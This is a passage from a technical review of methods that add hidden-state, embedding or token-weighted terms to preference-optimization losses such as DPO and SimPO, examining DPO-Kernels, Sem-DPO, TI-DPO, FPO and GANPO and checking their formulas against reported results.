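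The addition improved the overall unlearning score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. SimNPO's score rose from 0.774 to 0.813 on TOFU, which asks an 8B model to forget author biographies, and from 0.461 to 0.572 on a benchmark of news articles. Other results are better evidence about the cause. Training on the contrast first, with no forgetting objective, improved a later run of an unmodified unlearning method. With the contrast, forgotten knowledge was also harder to recover by further training. After plain SimNPO, 32 steps of fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap to the original model.

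Tang and Khanna also found that 94% of the 17,728 updates they measured moved the anchor away from the weighted average of the negatives. With many negatives, a step can lower the loss without doing this. Applying the loss to earlier layers harmed general performance more than it helped forgetting.

This is the best evidence among these methods that a contrast on hidden states can add to an output-level loss. It does not transfer directly to preference training, because forget and retain texts usually differ in subject. A paraphrase is also a natural positive example for a text to be forgotten, while the chosen response in a preference pair may differ from the rejected one in many ways.

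Some related methods act on hidden states without adding such a contrast. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses the SimPO loss to train an adapter that adjusts sparse features, which are directions in the hidden states that another network has learned to identify. The frozen-model edits by Zhang and colleagues also get their training signal from response scores. The same paper describes PaLRS, which extracts steering vectors from preference pairs without any training and reportedly matches or beats DPO and SimPO on mathematics and code. If simple vectors can do that, a contrastive loss has to outperform them as well as DPO to be worth the training.

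Explicit separation can also be redundant. *Right Makes Might* (2026) tried five hidden-state losses alongside reinforcement learning, and only pulling correct answers together helped consistently. The paper attributes this to the reward already separating correct from incorrect answers. DPO likewise ranks chosen responses above rejected ones.

### Safe versus harmful and better versus worse

Most of these results concern safety or forgetting, and harmful responses are probably easier to separate from safe ones than worse responses are from better ones.

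A response can be harmful on its own, but it is rejected only relative to the response it is paired with. If the question is why the sky is blue, the answer that air scatters blue light would be chosen over the answer that the sky reflects the ocean, but it could be rejected in favor of one that also explains why the sky isn't violet. Simko and colleagues can pull all harmful states toward one average because harmful responses form a stable class. An average over rejected responses would include good answers that were paired with better ones, and the same answer could be pushed in opposite directions in different pairs.

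Damage to the model's outputs also matters more in ordinary preference training than in safety training. A safety method can let the model produce nonsense in the harmful region, and pulling harmful states together even encourages uniform replies. A policy trained on ordinary preferences still has to write well on the same prompts that produced the rejected responses.

The labels also differ. Annotators can often agree that a response is dangerous, but ordinary preference labels are as noisy as *REAL* estimated. A representation loss trained on these noisy labels would separate some responses in the wrong direction.

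Safety pairs can be hard to separate. In the DPO-trained model that Khanna and colleagues examined, the centre of the safe responses was 5.16 from the centre of the openly unsafe ones but only 0.57 from the centre of the jailbreaks. Safety datasets can also contain pairs that differ in quality rather than safety, like the many pairs of two refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction between better and worse responses also has a simple form inside a model. *Alignment is Localized* took hidden states from a preference-trained model and inserted them into the base model. The difference between the states for chosen and rejected responses moved the base model toward the preferred behaviour, and a few directions accounted for nearly all of the effect. This is encouraging for a loss that acts on a small learned projection, but the directions came from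 a model that had already learned the preferences. They show how the model represents the distinction after preference training, and that representation may be clearer than any available to a loss at the start of training.

The safety results therefore probably overstate how much the same losses would help with ordinary preference pairs. Of the methods covered here, only RAHF trained hidden states toward a target on general-purpose preference data and beat DPO on most measures. It did so without pushing the two responses in a pair apart.

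## Comparing whole responses by embedding or log-ratio distance

Some methods described as semantic or triplet-based compute distances from a separate text encoder or from output probabilities, rather than from the policy's hidden states. The distance's effect on the policy depends on where it enters the loss, and in one case it may have no effect.

### An embedding term beside DPO

DPO-Kernels, by Das and colleagues, addresses a plausible weakness of DPO. Two responses can be about equally probable even though one fits the prompt much better, and DPO has no term for fit. The framework therefore adds a comparison of embeddings. Let $e$ be the text encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, and let $\gamma$ set how much the embeddings count. For each pair, training maximises

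$$z + \gamma s, \qquad z = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad s = \log\frac{e(x)\cdot e(y_w)}{e(x)\cdot e(y_l)}$$

minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The paper writes the embedding part in several ways. This version follows its description of $s$ as a comparison between two similarities to the prompt.

Das and colleagues state that setting $\gamma$ to zero recovers standard DPO, but their objective lacks DPO's logistic function, so its push on a pair never weakens, however well the policy already ranks the two responses. The objective is therefore close to the unweighted version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues warned could make a model degenerate, although the penalty may limit this effect.

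Because the encoder is frozen, $s$ is constant for each pair and gives the policy no gradient. The paper's appendix on gradients does derive a gradient for this term, but only by assuming that the embeddings are differentiable with respect to $\theta$. A table in the paper also describes the embeddings as adapting during policy training. Even if training did update the encoder, the gradient would change only the encoder's weights, because the two networks share no weights. The derivation would hold if the embeddings came from the policy itself, and DPO-Kernels would then have a true representation loss.

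Das and colleagues want the embeddings to break ties between equally probable responses and to hold back learning when the policy strongly prefers a response that the embeddings do not support. A constant can do neither. Inside a logistic function, the score would reweight the pairs, but this would work against the second aim. If the chosen response is less similar to the prompt than the rejected one in embedding space, so that $\gamma s$ is −2, the pair's initial weight rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the policy learns more from a pair whose chosen response the embeddings do not support.

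### Kernels on single numbers

The framework then applies kernels to these scores. A kernel normally measures the similarity of two vectors, but here each one takes a single number. For the probability part, the printed formulas are:

| Kernel | Formula | Where it is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | $(z+c)^d$ | At large $z$, and also at very negative $z$ if $d$ is even |
| RBF | $e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}$ | At $z = 0$ |
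| Mahalanobis | $e^{-(z-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$ | At $z = \mu$ |
| Spectral | $\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i z^2}\phi_i(z)$ | Depends on the functions $\phi_i$ |

The RBF (radial basis function) version can't be right as printed. It peaks when the policy gives both responses the same probability, so maximising it would erase the preference. With $\sigma = 1$, it falls from 1 at $z = 0$ to 0.14 at $z = 2$, where the policy correctly favours the chosen response. Minimising it would also fail, because that would widen the gap regardless of which response the policy already favoured. The Mahalanobis version makes more sense if $\mu$ is positive, since it then sets a target gap. Das and colleagues report that RBF was their best single kernel, so their code probably differs from the printed RBF formula.

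Where the kernel is applied also determines whether the encoder affects training. The main objective applies it to the whole sum, $\kappa(z + \gamma s)$. If the kernel is a square, the gradient through $z$ has weight $2(z + \gamma s + c)$, so the embedding score changes how much each pair counts. At least while this weight is positive, the policy learns more from pairs with higher embedding scores, as intended. But the detailed formulas apply the kernel to each part separately and add the results, so the embedding part is again a constant and doesn't affect the gradient.

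The most elaborate version, a hierarchical mixture of kernels, combines all four:

$$\kappa = \tau_1(\lambda_1\kappa_{\text{RBF}} + \lambda_2\kappa_{\text{poly}}) + \tau_2(\lambda_3\kappa_{\text{spectral}} + \lambda_4\kappa_{\text{Mahalanobis}})$$

Training adjusts the weights $\tau$ and $\lambda$, with an entropy term to stop one kernel from dominating. The formulas use the same weights for the probability and embedding parts, so the embeddings could shift the kernel mixture and thereby change how the policy learns from its own probabilities. Das and colleagues also propose choosing a kernel from the distances between the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The shared weights and the kernel choice both let a frozen encoder influence training, but neither gives the policy a direction for moving its representation of any response.

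### What the DPO-Kernels results can show

Das and colleagues ran experiments with Llama 3.3 and 12 preference datasets. Six of the datasets have human annotations, including HH-RLHF and two collections from Chatbot Arena. Five are synthetic, including UltraFeedback, and one comes from web forums. They evaluated factuality, reasoning, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They report that the hybrid loss beat DPO throughout, even without a special kernel, and that the mixture was often the best version. The RBF kernel and the mixture did particularly well on safety and truthfulness.

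The comparison without a special kernel is the closest to an ablation of the embedding term. If the code used the plain sum $z + \gamma s$ with a frozen encoder, the term cannot have caused the improvement, but the missing logistic function, different tuning or chance could have. If the code combined the scores in another way, the encoder might have contributed. A run with $\gamma = 0$ and everything else unchanged would show whether the embedding term caused any of the improvement.

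The mixture takes three to four times as much compute as DPO, which Das and colleagues attribute to balancing the kernels. But the kernels as published act on only one or two numbers per pair, which takes negligible compute next to running a language model. The formulas alone therefore don't explain the extra compute, and they suggest that a more efficient implementation is possible.

### Sem-DPO: distance as a weight on each pair

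A frozen encoder can have a clear effect if its score multiplies the loss. *Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to prompt engineering. A user writes a short description $x$ of an image, a language model rewrites it, and an image generator draws the result. The responses $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two rewrites of $x$. Training may favour rewrites that produce a more attractive picture of something the user did not ask for.

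Sem-DPO measures the cosine distance $d$ between the frozen encoder's vectors for the description and the chosen rewrite, then scales the DPO loss for that pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sem-DPO}} = e^{-\alpha\, d(x,\,y_w)}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

With $\alpha = 8$, the setting in the main experiments, a chosen rewrite at a distance of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.67, and one at a distance of 0.3 gets 0.09. The encoder can compute all the weights before training starts. Sem-DPO added about ten minutes to a DPO run of roughly an hour.

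Sem-DPO only scales down the ordinary DPO gradient for each pair, which reduces the influence of a bad example. If the chosen rewrite has drifted from the description and the rejected one is faithful, training still favours the drifted one, though weakly. The formula doesn't include the rejected rewrite's distance from the description. By contrast, an added attraction term would pull the policy's own rewrites or hidden states toward the description even when no pair in the data favoured that direction.

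To create the preference data, Mohamed and colleagues generated candidate rewrites for 50,000 descriptions and drew an image from each with Stable Diffusion v1.4. ImageReward, a model that predicts human judgments of images, then decided which rewrites to label as chosen. For testing, they used 200 descriptions from each of three datasets. The table shows CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches the original description, with Qwen-1.5B as the policy:

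| Source of the prompt | COCO | DiffusionDB | Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's description | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.268 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.242 |
| DPO | 0.256 | 0.248 | 0.255 |
| Sem-DPO | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.273 |

Sem-DPO also beat DPO by CLIP score with GPT-2 as the policy. Across both policy models, its advantage ranged from about 2% to 10%, less than the 8% to 12% in the abstract. In direct comparisons with DPO, it won on 53.5% of prompts by CLIP score and, by two models of human preference, on 57.2% (PickScore) and 67.3% (HPSv2.1).

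In Mohamed and colleagues' results, most of the semantic drift they attribute to DPO arises before DPO training. DPO's images match the descriptions less well than images generated from the users' own words, but better than the supervised model's images. The same holds with GPT-2 on all three datasets. If DPO training started from the supervised model, as is usual, it reversed some of the drift, and Sem-DPO reversed more. This also rules out the possibility that Sem-DPO's small weights help simply by reducing the amount of training, because less training would leave the policy closer to the supervised model, which has the lowest CLIP scores.

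Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives DPO exactly, so varying $\alpha$ works as an ablation of the weighting. The CLIP score peaked at about 0.272 with $\alpha = 4$ and fell to about 0.266 with $\alpha = 15$, where too many pairs had lost almost all their weight. This ablation doesn't show whether semantic distance matters or whether any uneven weights would have the same effect. Shuffling the same weights among the pairs would test this.

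Sem-DPO's theoretical guarantee doesn't limit how far its rewrites can drift from the description. Mohamed and colleagues prove that the distance from the description to the image is at most the distance from the description to the rewrite plus the image generator's own error. This bound is the triangle inequality, so it holds just as well for a policy trained with DPO.

The weighting would also be risky outside prompt engineering, because an answer, unlike a rewritten prompt, shouldn't mean roughly the same thing as what the user wrote. "Rayleigh scattering" is a correct answer to "Why is the sky blue?", but an encoder might place it farther from the question than a wrong answer that repeats the words "sky" and "blue". Sem-DPO would then give less weight to a pair in which annotators had preferred the correct answer. The hard-triplet test by Blair and colleagues is another reason to be cautious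 about using text similarity as a guide to preference.

### TI-DPO: token weights and a generated anchor

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a contrastive loss. Its method, TI-DPO, has an anchor, a positive, a negative and a margin. It also weights every token in the DPO term.

To find the weights, TI-DPO runs the model over a response and takes the highest next-token score at the last position. It then measures how sensitive that score is to each token's input embedding. The final weight is a mixture, with 70% from this sensitivity and 30% from a bell curve centred on the middle of the response, which is there because language models tend to neglect the middle of long texts. The weights multiply the token log-ratios in DPO:

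$$\Delta = \sum_t w_t^{w}\, b_t - \sum_t w_t^{l}\, c_t, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Here $b_t$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for the $t$-th token of the chosen response, and $c_t$ is the same for the rejected response. In an example about a headache, "medical", "attention" and "promptly" get high weights in the chosen answer, as do "painkillers" and "casually" in the rejected one. The weights are calculated without the preference label, although they look sensible here. A token gets a high sensitivity score because it affects the model's next prediction, which may not be why an annotator liked or disliked the response.

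For the triplet loss, the policy generates a third response as the anchor. In the headache example, the anchor recommends rest and a doctor if the symptoms get worse, which is better than the rejected answer and less cautious than the chosen one. With $d_t$ for the anchor's token log-ratios and $m$ for the margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_t (d_t - b_t)^2 - \sum_t (c_t - d_t)^2 + m\Big)$$

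Yang and colleagues describe the three responses as points in a continuous preference space. Each coordinate is a ratio of output probabilities for one token, so the triplet term is an output-level loss that uses no hidden states and doesn't measure meaning. It compares tokens by position, such as the fifth token of one response with the fifth of another, whatever those tokens are. Two answers with no words in common are at distance zero if training has changed the probabilities of their tokens by the same factors.

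The formula above follows the gradient derivation in the paper's appendix. The published algorithm doesn't quite match it, because the step that should compute the triplet distances refers instead to the equation for $\Delta$, the weighted DPO gap. Taken literally, the loss would be $\max(0, \Delta + m)$, and minimising it would lower the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The reference is presumably a mistake. The paper also describes the anchor in two ways. The main text generates it using the chosen response as the starting context, while the algorithm simply samples it from the policy.

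### What the triplet term does to probabilities

Every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so all the distances are zero, and the triplet loss equals its margin but has no gradient. The weighted DPO term has to change the policy before the triplet term can affect training.

After that, the direct push is $2(d_t - b_t)$ on the log-probability of a chosen token and $2(c_t - d_t)$ on that of a rejected token. A calculation for a single position, with a margin of 0.5 and an anchor log-ratio of zero, shows how much the result can vary:

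| Chosen $b_t$ | Rejected $c_t$ | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −1.0 | −1.1 | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

In the first row, both tokens lose probability. The second row is a case of likelihood displacement, and the triplet term pulls the chosen token's probability back up. In the third, the term lowers the chosen token's probability and raises the rejected token's, the reverse of the labeled preference. This happens because a squared distance has no sign, so the loss moves the rejected token away from the anchor even if that makes it more probable.

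The weighted DPO term pushes in the right direction in all three cases, but it may be weaker than the triplet term. Yang and colleagues set both $\beta$ and the triplet term's weight to 0.1. The DPO push on a token is then at most 0.1 times the token's weight, while the triplet push on the chosen token in the third row would be 0.2.

The anchor's tokens receive a push of $2(b_t - c_t)$, which doesn't depend on whether the anchor is a good answer. If the policy samples the anchor from the prompt alone, these pushes average out over many samples, apart from the effect of the cutoff at zero. With one sample per pair, they mostly add noise.

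The effect in the second row is probably the most useful. Log-ratios of text sampled from the policy itself are, on average, zero or slightly positive. Pulling the chosen response toward them limits how far its probability can fall, which ordinary DPO does not limit. A much simpler penalty on $b_t$, with no anchor or rejected response, might achieve the same.

### The TI-DPO results and ablation

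Yang and colleagues tested TI-DPO on two Llama models and Mistral-7B. Its reported average over six benchmarks was 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 62.1 for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers to each prompt. The largest gain over DPO was on the programming benchmark HumanEval, from 61.0 to 67.0. GRPO did better than TI-DPO on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

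The paper's own results for each model do not support TI-DPO's lead over GRPO. They give TI-DPO an average of about 61.9, while GRPO's stays at 62.1. The difference arises because TI-DPO's summary scores on three benchmarks are each about 0.7 points too high. TI-DPO still leads DPO by more than four points with either average. TIS-DPO, which also weights tokens but has no triplet loss, averaged 61.1, so a token-weighted method can achieve most of the gain over DPO without a triplet loss.

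The ablation on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separates the two parts of TI-DPO:

| Category | Before training | Uniform token weights | No triplet loss | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 63.4 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| Reasoning | 26.6 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 34.6 |
| Code | 28.0 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| Instruction following | 51.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
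| Reliability | 76.8 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 86.8 |

Removing the triplet loss lowers every score, by 2.4 points on average, or a little over a third of the improvement over the starting model. Making the token weights uniform lowers scores by about 4 points. Both parts therefore appear to help, the weights more than the triplet loss. The ablation covers one small model, and its category scores are on a different scale from the main benchmark scores. For example, the full method scores 63.5 for instruction following in the ablation but 82.0 on IFEval with the 3B Llama model.

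These results support adding the triplet term to a weighted DPO loss, but not the explanation that the term guides the policy through a semantic space, since no part of the loss measures semantics. The paper's theorems don't support that explanation either, because they concern the token weights and assume that those weights identify the tokens that matter.

Yang and colleagues also trained on data with deliberately wrong labels. With 40% label noise, DPO's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 60.1%, while TI-DPO's fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. This robustness is useful because preference data can be noisy, but the test used the full method, so we can't tell which part was responsible. TI-DPO takes roughly twice as long to train as DPO, mainly because of the extra backward pass that computes the token weights.

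## Holding the policy's representations close to a reference model's

A representation loss doesn't have to separate chosen responses from rejected ones. It can instead compare two models reading the same response, and penalise the policy when its hidden states drift away from the reference model's. The simplest version is a squared distance averaged over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t^{(\ell)}(\theta) - h_t^{(\ell)}(\text{ref})\big\|^2$$

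The representation loss needs no preference labels. It starts at zero and grows as training changes the policy. While the output-level loss trains the policy to match the preferences, the representation loss limits other changes to it.

DPO already limits how far the policy's output probabilities move from the reference model's, because the objective behind it penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them. Jiang and colleagues, who developed GANPO, argue that such measures track wording rather than meaning. For example, "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" are both greetings but share no words, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ by one letter. In their illustration, the two greetings are close together in hidden-state space and "Hit there" is farther away.

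Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, make the same criticism of KL penalties in RLHF, but they address it at the output rather than in the hidden states. Their Wasserstein penalty for moving probability from one token to another increases with the distance between the tokens, so a shift from "Hi" to "Hello" can be penalized less than a shift from "Hi" to "Hit". It outperformed penalties based on KL and related divergences. A penalty on hidden states therefore has to outperform this kind of output penalty as well as plain KL.

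### From hidden states to features

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025; first version November 2024) introduced feature-level constrained preference optimization (FPO), the earlier of the two main methods. FPO uses a sparse autoencoder to convert the hidden states into features, then measures drift in those features.

A single coordinate of a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because it responds to many unrelated things. One hypothesis, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises, is that a model fits more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to pull them apart. It expands the hidden state $h$ into a much longer vector $c$, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from $c$:

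$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \mu\|c\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous active features. Training uses hidden states from ordinary text and needs no labels. If training succeeds, individual entries of $c$ correspond to things a person could name, such as French text or JSON formatting. The autoencoder that Yin and colleagues used with Gemma-2-2B has about 16,000 features, and fewer than 50 of them are noticeably active at once.

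Training such networks for every layer takes a lot of compute, so Yin and colleagues used the autoencoders that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released in *Gemma Scope* for all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The autoencoder stays frozen during preference training, but its input is the policy's hidden states, so gradients pass through it into the policy. FPO therefore has a true representation loss, unlike DPO-Kernels, whose frozen encoder takes only text as input.

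### The constraint in FPO

FPO is based on token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO), which adds an explicit KL penalty at every position of a response. Computing this penalty requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, or about 260 million numbers for Gemma and a text of 1,024 tokens.

FPO replaces the KL penalty with a comparison of features. It averages the feature vectors over the response's tokens and compares the averages for the policy and the reference model:

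$$D(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I}\big(\bar c_i^{\,\theta}(y) - \bar c_i^{\,\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2$$

The set $I$ contains the $k$ most active features of each model. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(u)$, with

$$u = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma_{\text{ref}} - \alpha\beta\big(D(y_l) - \text{sg}[D(y_w)]\big)$$

The margin $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is the first difference, but computed with the reference model's probabilities, so without the last term FPO would be DPO with SimPO's division by length. FPO replaces TDPO's token-level penalty but keeps DPO's comparison with the reference probabilities. The stop-gradient operator sg holds $D(y_w)$ constant when gradients are computed.

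Because the responses are fixed, the reference model can process them once before training. FPO stores one margin per pair and a short list of feature values per response, so the reference model doesn't take up memory during training.

### Which responses FPO restrains

The loss falls as $u$ rises, and one way to raise $u$ is to shrink $D(y_l)$, which keeps the policy's features near the reference model's on the rejected response. $D(y_w)$ enters $u$ with the opposite sign, so without the stop-gradient, training could lower the loss by driving the features of the chosen response away from the reference model's. The stop-gradient removes that incentive, but FPO still directly restrains the policy only on rejected responses. Any restraint on chosen responses has to come through shared weights.

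The restraint is also weak. The gradient of the loss with respect to $D(y_l)$ has magnitude $\alpha\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.025 at the start of training with the published settings of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Because $\beta$ is small, FPO also trains almost as hard on pairs that it already ranks correctly as on those that it doesn't. If the gap in average log-probability grows by a full unit per token, $u$ rises by only 0.1 and the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.475. SimPO, which also divides by length, used $\beta = 2$ in the same experiments.

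Yin and colleagues support the switch from KL to features with a proof. If the autoencoder reconstructs the last layer accurately and the two models' next-token scores differ only slightly, then the KL divergence at a position is at most a constant times the squared difference between the two feature vectors there. This bound doesn't cover the loss FPO uses, because FPO averages the features over positions before comparing them. If a feature rises by 1 at one token and falls by 1 at another, the average is unchanged and $D$ is zero, although the policy's predictions may have changed at both tokens.

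### FPO's results

Yin and colleagues first trained base Gemma 2 models to hold conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback with each method. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions. The table gives the share of comparisons that FPO won, so 50% is a tie. Length-controlled rates correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| FPO against | 2B, length-controlled | 2B, raw | 9B, length-controlled | 9B, raw |
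|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 54.7% | 55.1% | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 50.8% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| TDPO-1 | 51.5% | 54.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| TDPO-2 | 50.9% | 54.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| SimPO | 51.1% | 52.2% | 50.2% | 51.8% |

The abstract reports an improvement of more than 5 points over state-of-the-art baselines, but FPO outperformed only the model with no preference training by that much. Its length-controlled lead over the preference-trained models is at most 1.7 points, and on the 9B model it ties with TDPO-2.

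An additional experiment on the 2B model added a KL penalty to SimPO, making it the closest output-level alternative to FPO. FPO had a higher raw win rate (51.8% to 50.8%), but SimPO with the KL penalty had a higher length-controlled win rate (50.6% to 50.2%). FPO also ranked slightly more training pairs correctly (64.1% to 63.6%) and produced slightly more varied text. These results suggest that a feature constraint can replace a KL penalty, but not that it works better.

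FPO used about 17% less memory than TDPO-2 and about as much as SimPO, which has no reference model. It saves memory by avoiding vocabulary-sized calculations and storing the reference values in advance, neither of which requires sparse features. An averaged hidden state has only a few thousand numbers, so it would also take little space to store. FPO would have to outperform a squared distance between averaged hidden states to justify using the autoencoder.

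The constraint worked best near the output. With the autoencoder at the last layer, layer 25, the policy ranked 64.1% of pairs correctly. Adding a second constraint at layer 24 lowered this to 58.2%, and constraints at layers 0, 12 and 25 lowered it to 51.4%, barely better than guessing. Stronger settings of $\alpha$ also hurt preference learning, because the constraint competes with the preference objective.

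### Whether the features matter

FPO can also constrain only selected features, and this had much larger effects than those seen in the win rates. Constraining the features for French cut the share of French output from 80% to 3%. Other languages were less affected, with output rates of 45% for German and 50% for Italian. Constraining the JSON feature lowered JSON accuracy from 0.46 to 0.04 and left other formatting skills largely intact. Yin and colleagues also found that the success rate of attacks rose from 30% to 80% when they constrained features related to safety, and fell to 5% when they constrained features related to harm.

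If the constraint holds a feature at the reference model's level, it should stop training from teaching the associated behaviour. Some results fit this explanation, but others are harder to explain this way, such as a fall in positive sentiment from 65% to 5%, which would require a reference model that was almost never positive. The experiments compare settings of the constraint with one another, so they don't establish whether it preserves the reference model's behaviour or suppresses the selected features.

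*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general doubt about what sparse autoencoders learn. It compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions did nearly as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and at predicting properties of a text from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and equally well at editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Random features might therefore serve FPO just as well if it uses features only as a measure of distance that takes little compute, but the doubt is more serious if FPO is meant to control named behaviours.

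A frozen autoencoder may also stop fitting the policy as training changes the policy. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) trained models repeatedly on generated text and found that an autoencoder fitted to the first model reconstructed later ones progressively worse. The drift was largest in the deeper layers, where FPO works best. Further training of the autoencoder removed most of the reconstruction error, but in one model family it didn't restore the usefulness of individual features. One pass of preference training at a low learning rate changes a model much less than several generations of retraining, so the mismatch may be small for FPO.

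FPO needs an autoencoder that fits the policy's architecture. The later *Gemma Scope 2* release provides autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For other models, researchers have to train their own, as *SAEPO* (2026) did for Qwen3 and OLMo-3 to help assign credit in reinforcement learning. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from sparse features and uses it to filter responses for repeated rounds of DPO. Neither method uses the features to restrain the policy.

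### GANPO: one training step

GANPO, which Jiang and colleagues presented in January 2026, replaces the fixed distance with a learned one. It trains the policy's hidden states to have the same distribution as the reference model's. The usual divergences require a formula for the probability of each hidden state, and no such formula is available. GANPO therefore borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. If the best possible discriminator can't distinguish two sets of samples, they have the same distribution. In GANPO, the reference model's hidden states serve as the real samples.

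A training step starts with a batch of preference pairs. The policy and the frozen reference model both read each chosen and each rejected response, and GANPO keeps their last-layer hidden states:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $h_\theta^w$ | $h_\theta^l$ |
| Reference model | $h_{\text{ref}}^w$ | $h_{\text{ref}}^l$ |

Each entry is a sequence of vectors, one per token. Two discriminators, one positive and one negative, take these sequences as input. Each discriminator is a small transformer (two layers for Gemma, four for Llama) that averages over tokens at the end and outputs a single score $C$.

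The discriminators learn from comparisons between groups of sequences. For groups $a$ and $b$, with $\bar C$ for a group's average score, the comparison loss is

$$\ell(a,b) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(a)-\bar C(b))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\bar C(a)-C(b))\big]$$

It is low when the sequences in $a$ score above those in $b$. The two discriminators minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = \ell_{\text{pos}}(h_{\text{ref}}^w, h_\theta^w) + \ell_{\text{pos}}(h_\theta^w, h_{\text{ref}}^l)$$

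$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = \ell_{\text{neg}}(h_{\text{ref}}^l, h_\theta^l) + \ell_{\text{neg}}(h_\theta^l, h_{\text{ref}}^w)$$

The positive discriminator learns to score the reference model's states on chosen responses highest, then the policy's states on chosen responses, then the reference model's states on rejected responses. The negative discriminator learns to score the reference model's states on rejected responses highest, then the policy's states on rejected responses, then the reference model's states on chosen responses.

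After updating the discriminators, GANPO updates the policy on the ordinary preference loss plus an adversarial loss, with a weight $\lambda$ of 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\ell_{\text{pos}}(h_{\text{ref}}^w, h_\theta^w) - \ell_{\text{neg}}(h_{\text{ref}}^l, h_\theta^l)$$

The minus signs make the policy's objective oppose the discriminators'. The policy lowers this loss by raising the scores the discriminators give its hidden states, until they can't distinguish those states from the reference model's.

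Suppose the positive discriminator gives the reference model's chosen states an average score of 2 and the policy's a score of 1. The push on the policy's score has strength $\sigma(1-2)$, or about 0.27. If the policy's states score −1, the strength is only about 0.05. The pull toward the reference model is therefore weakest when the policy has drifted so far that the discriminator can easily separate its states from the reference model's. Jiang and colleagues limit how sharply the discriminators' scores can change with their inputs, which should make such large score gaps less common.

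### How the preference reaches the policy

Each of the two terms in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ compares the two models on the same response. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$ compare chosen responses with rejected ones, and they train the discriminators, not the policy. They influence the policy by shaping the score it is trained to raise. If the positive discriminator has learned to give rejected responses low scores, it pushes the policy's hidden states for chosen responses away from whatever features mark a rejected response.

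This influence can work against the restraint at the start of training. The policy and the reference model are then identical, so the first comparison in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$ gives the discriminator no difference to learn, but the second already lets it separate chosen from rejected responses. The policy receives a push of strength 0.5 toward higher scores, and because the discriminator has learned only the direction from rejected to chosen, this push moves the policy away from the reference model. Once the policy has moved, the first comparison trains the discriminator to detect the difference and pull the policy back.

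GANPO's loss therefore combines restraint and contrast. Jiang and colleagues prove that their penalty is a proper divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match, but the proof assumes discriminators trained on the first comparison alone. In their experiments, GANPO also produced wider gaps between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses than DPO or SimPO did, whereas a pure restraint would more naturally narrow them.

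### GANPO's win rates

Jiang and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, using GANPO as an addition to DPO and to SimPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model and preference loss | Alone | With GANPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 27.79% | 29.69% | 1.90 |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 36.03% | 36.74% | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 32.34% | 33.87% | 1.53 |
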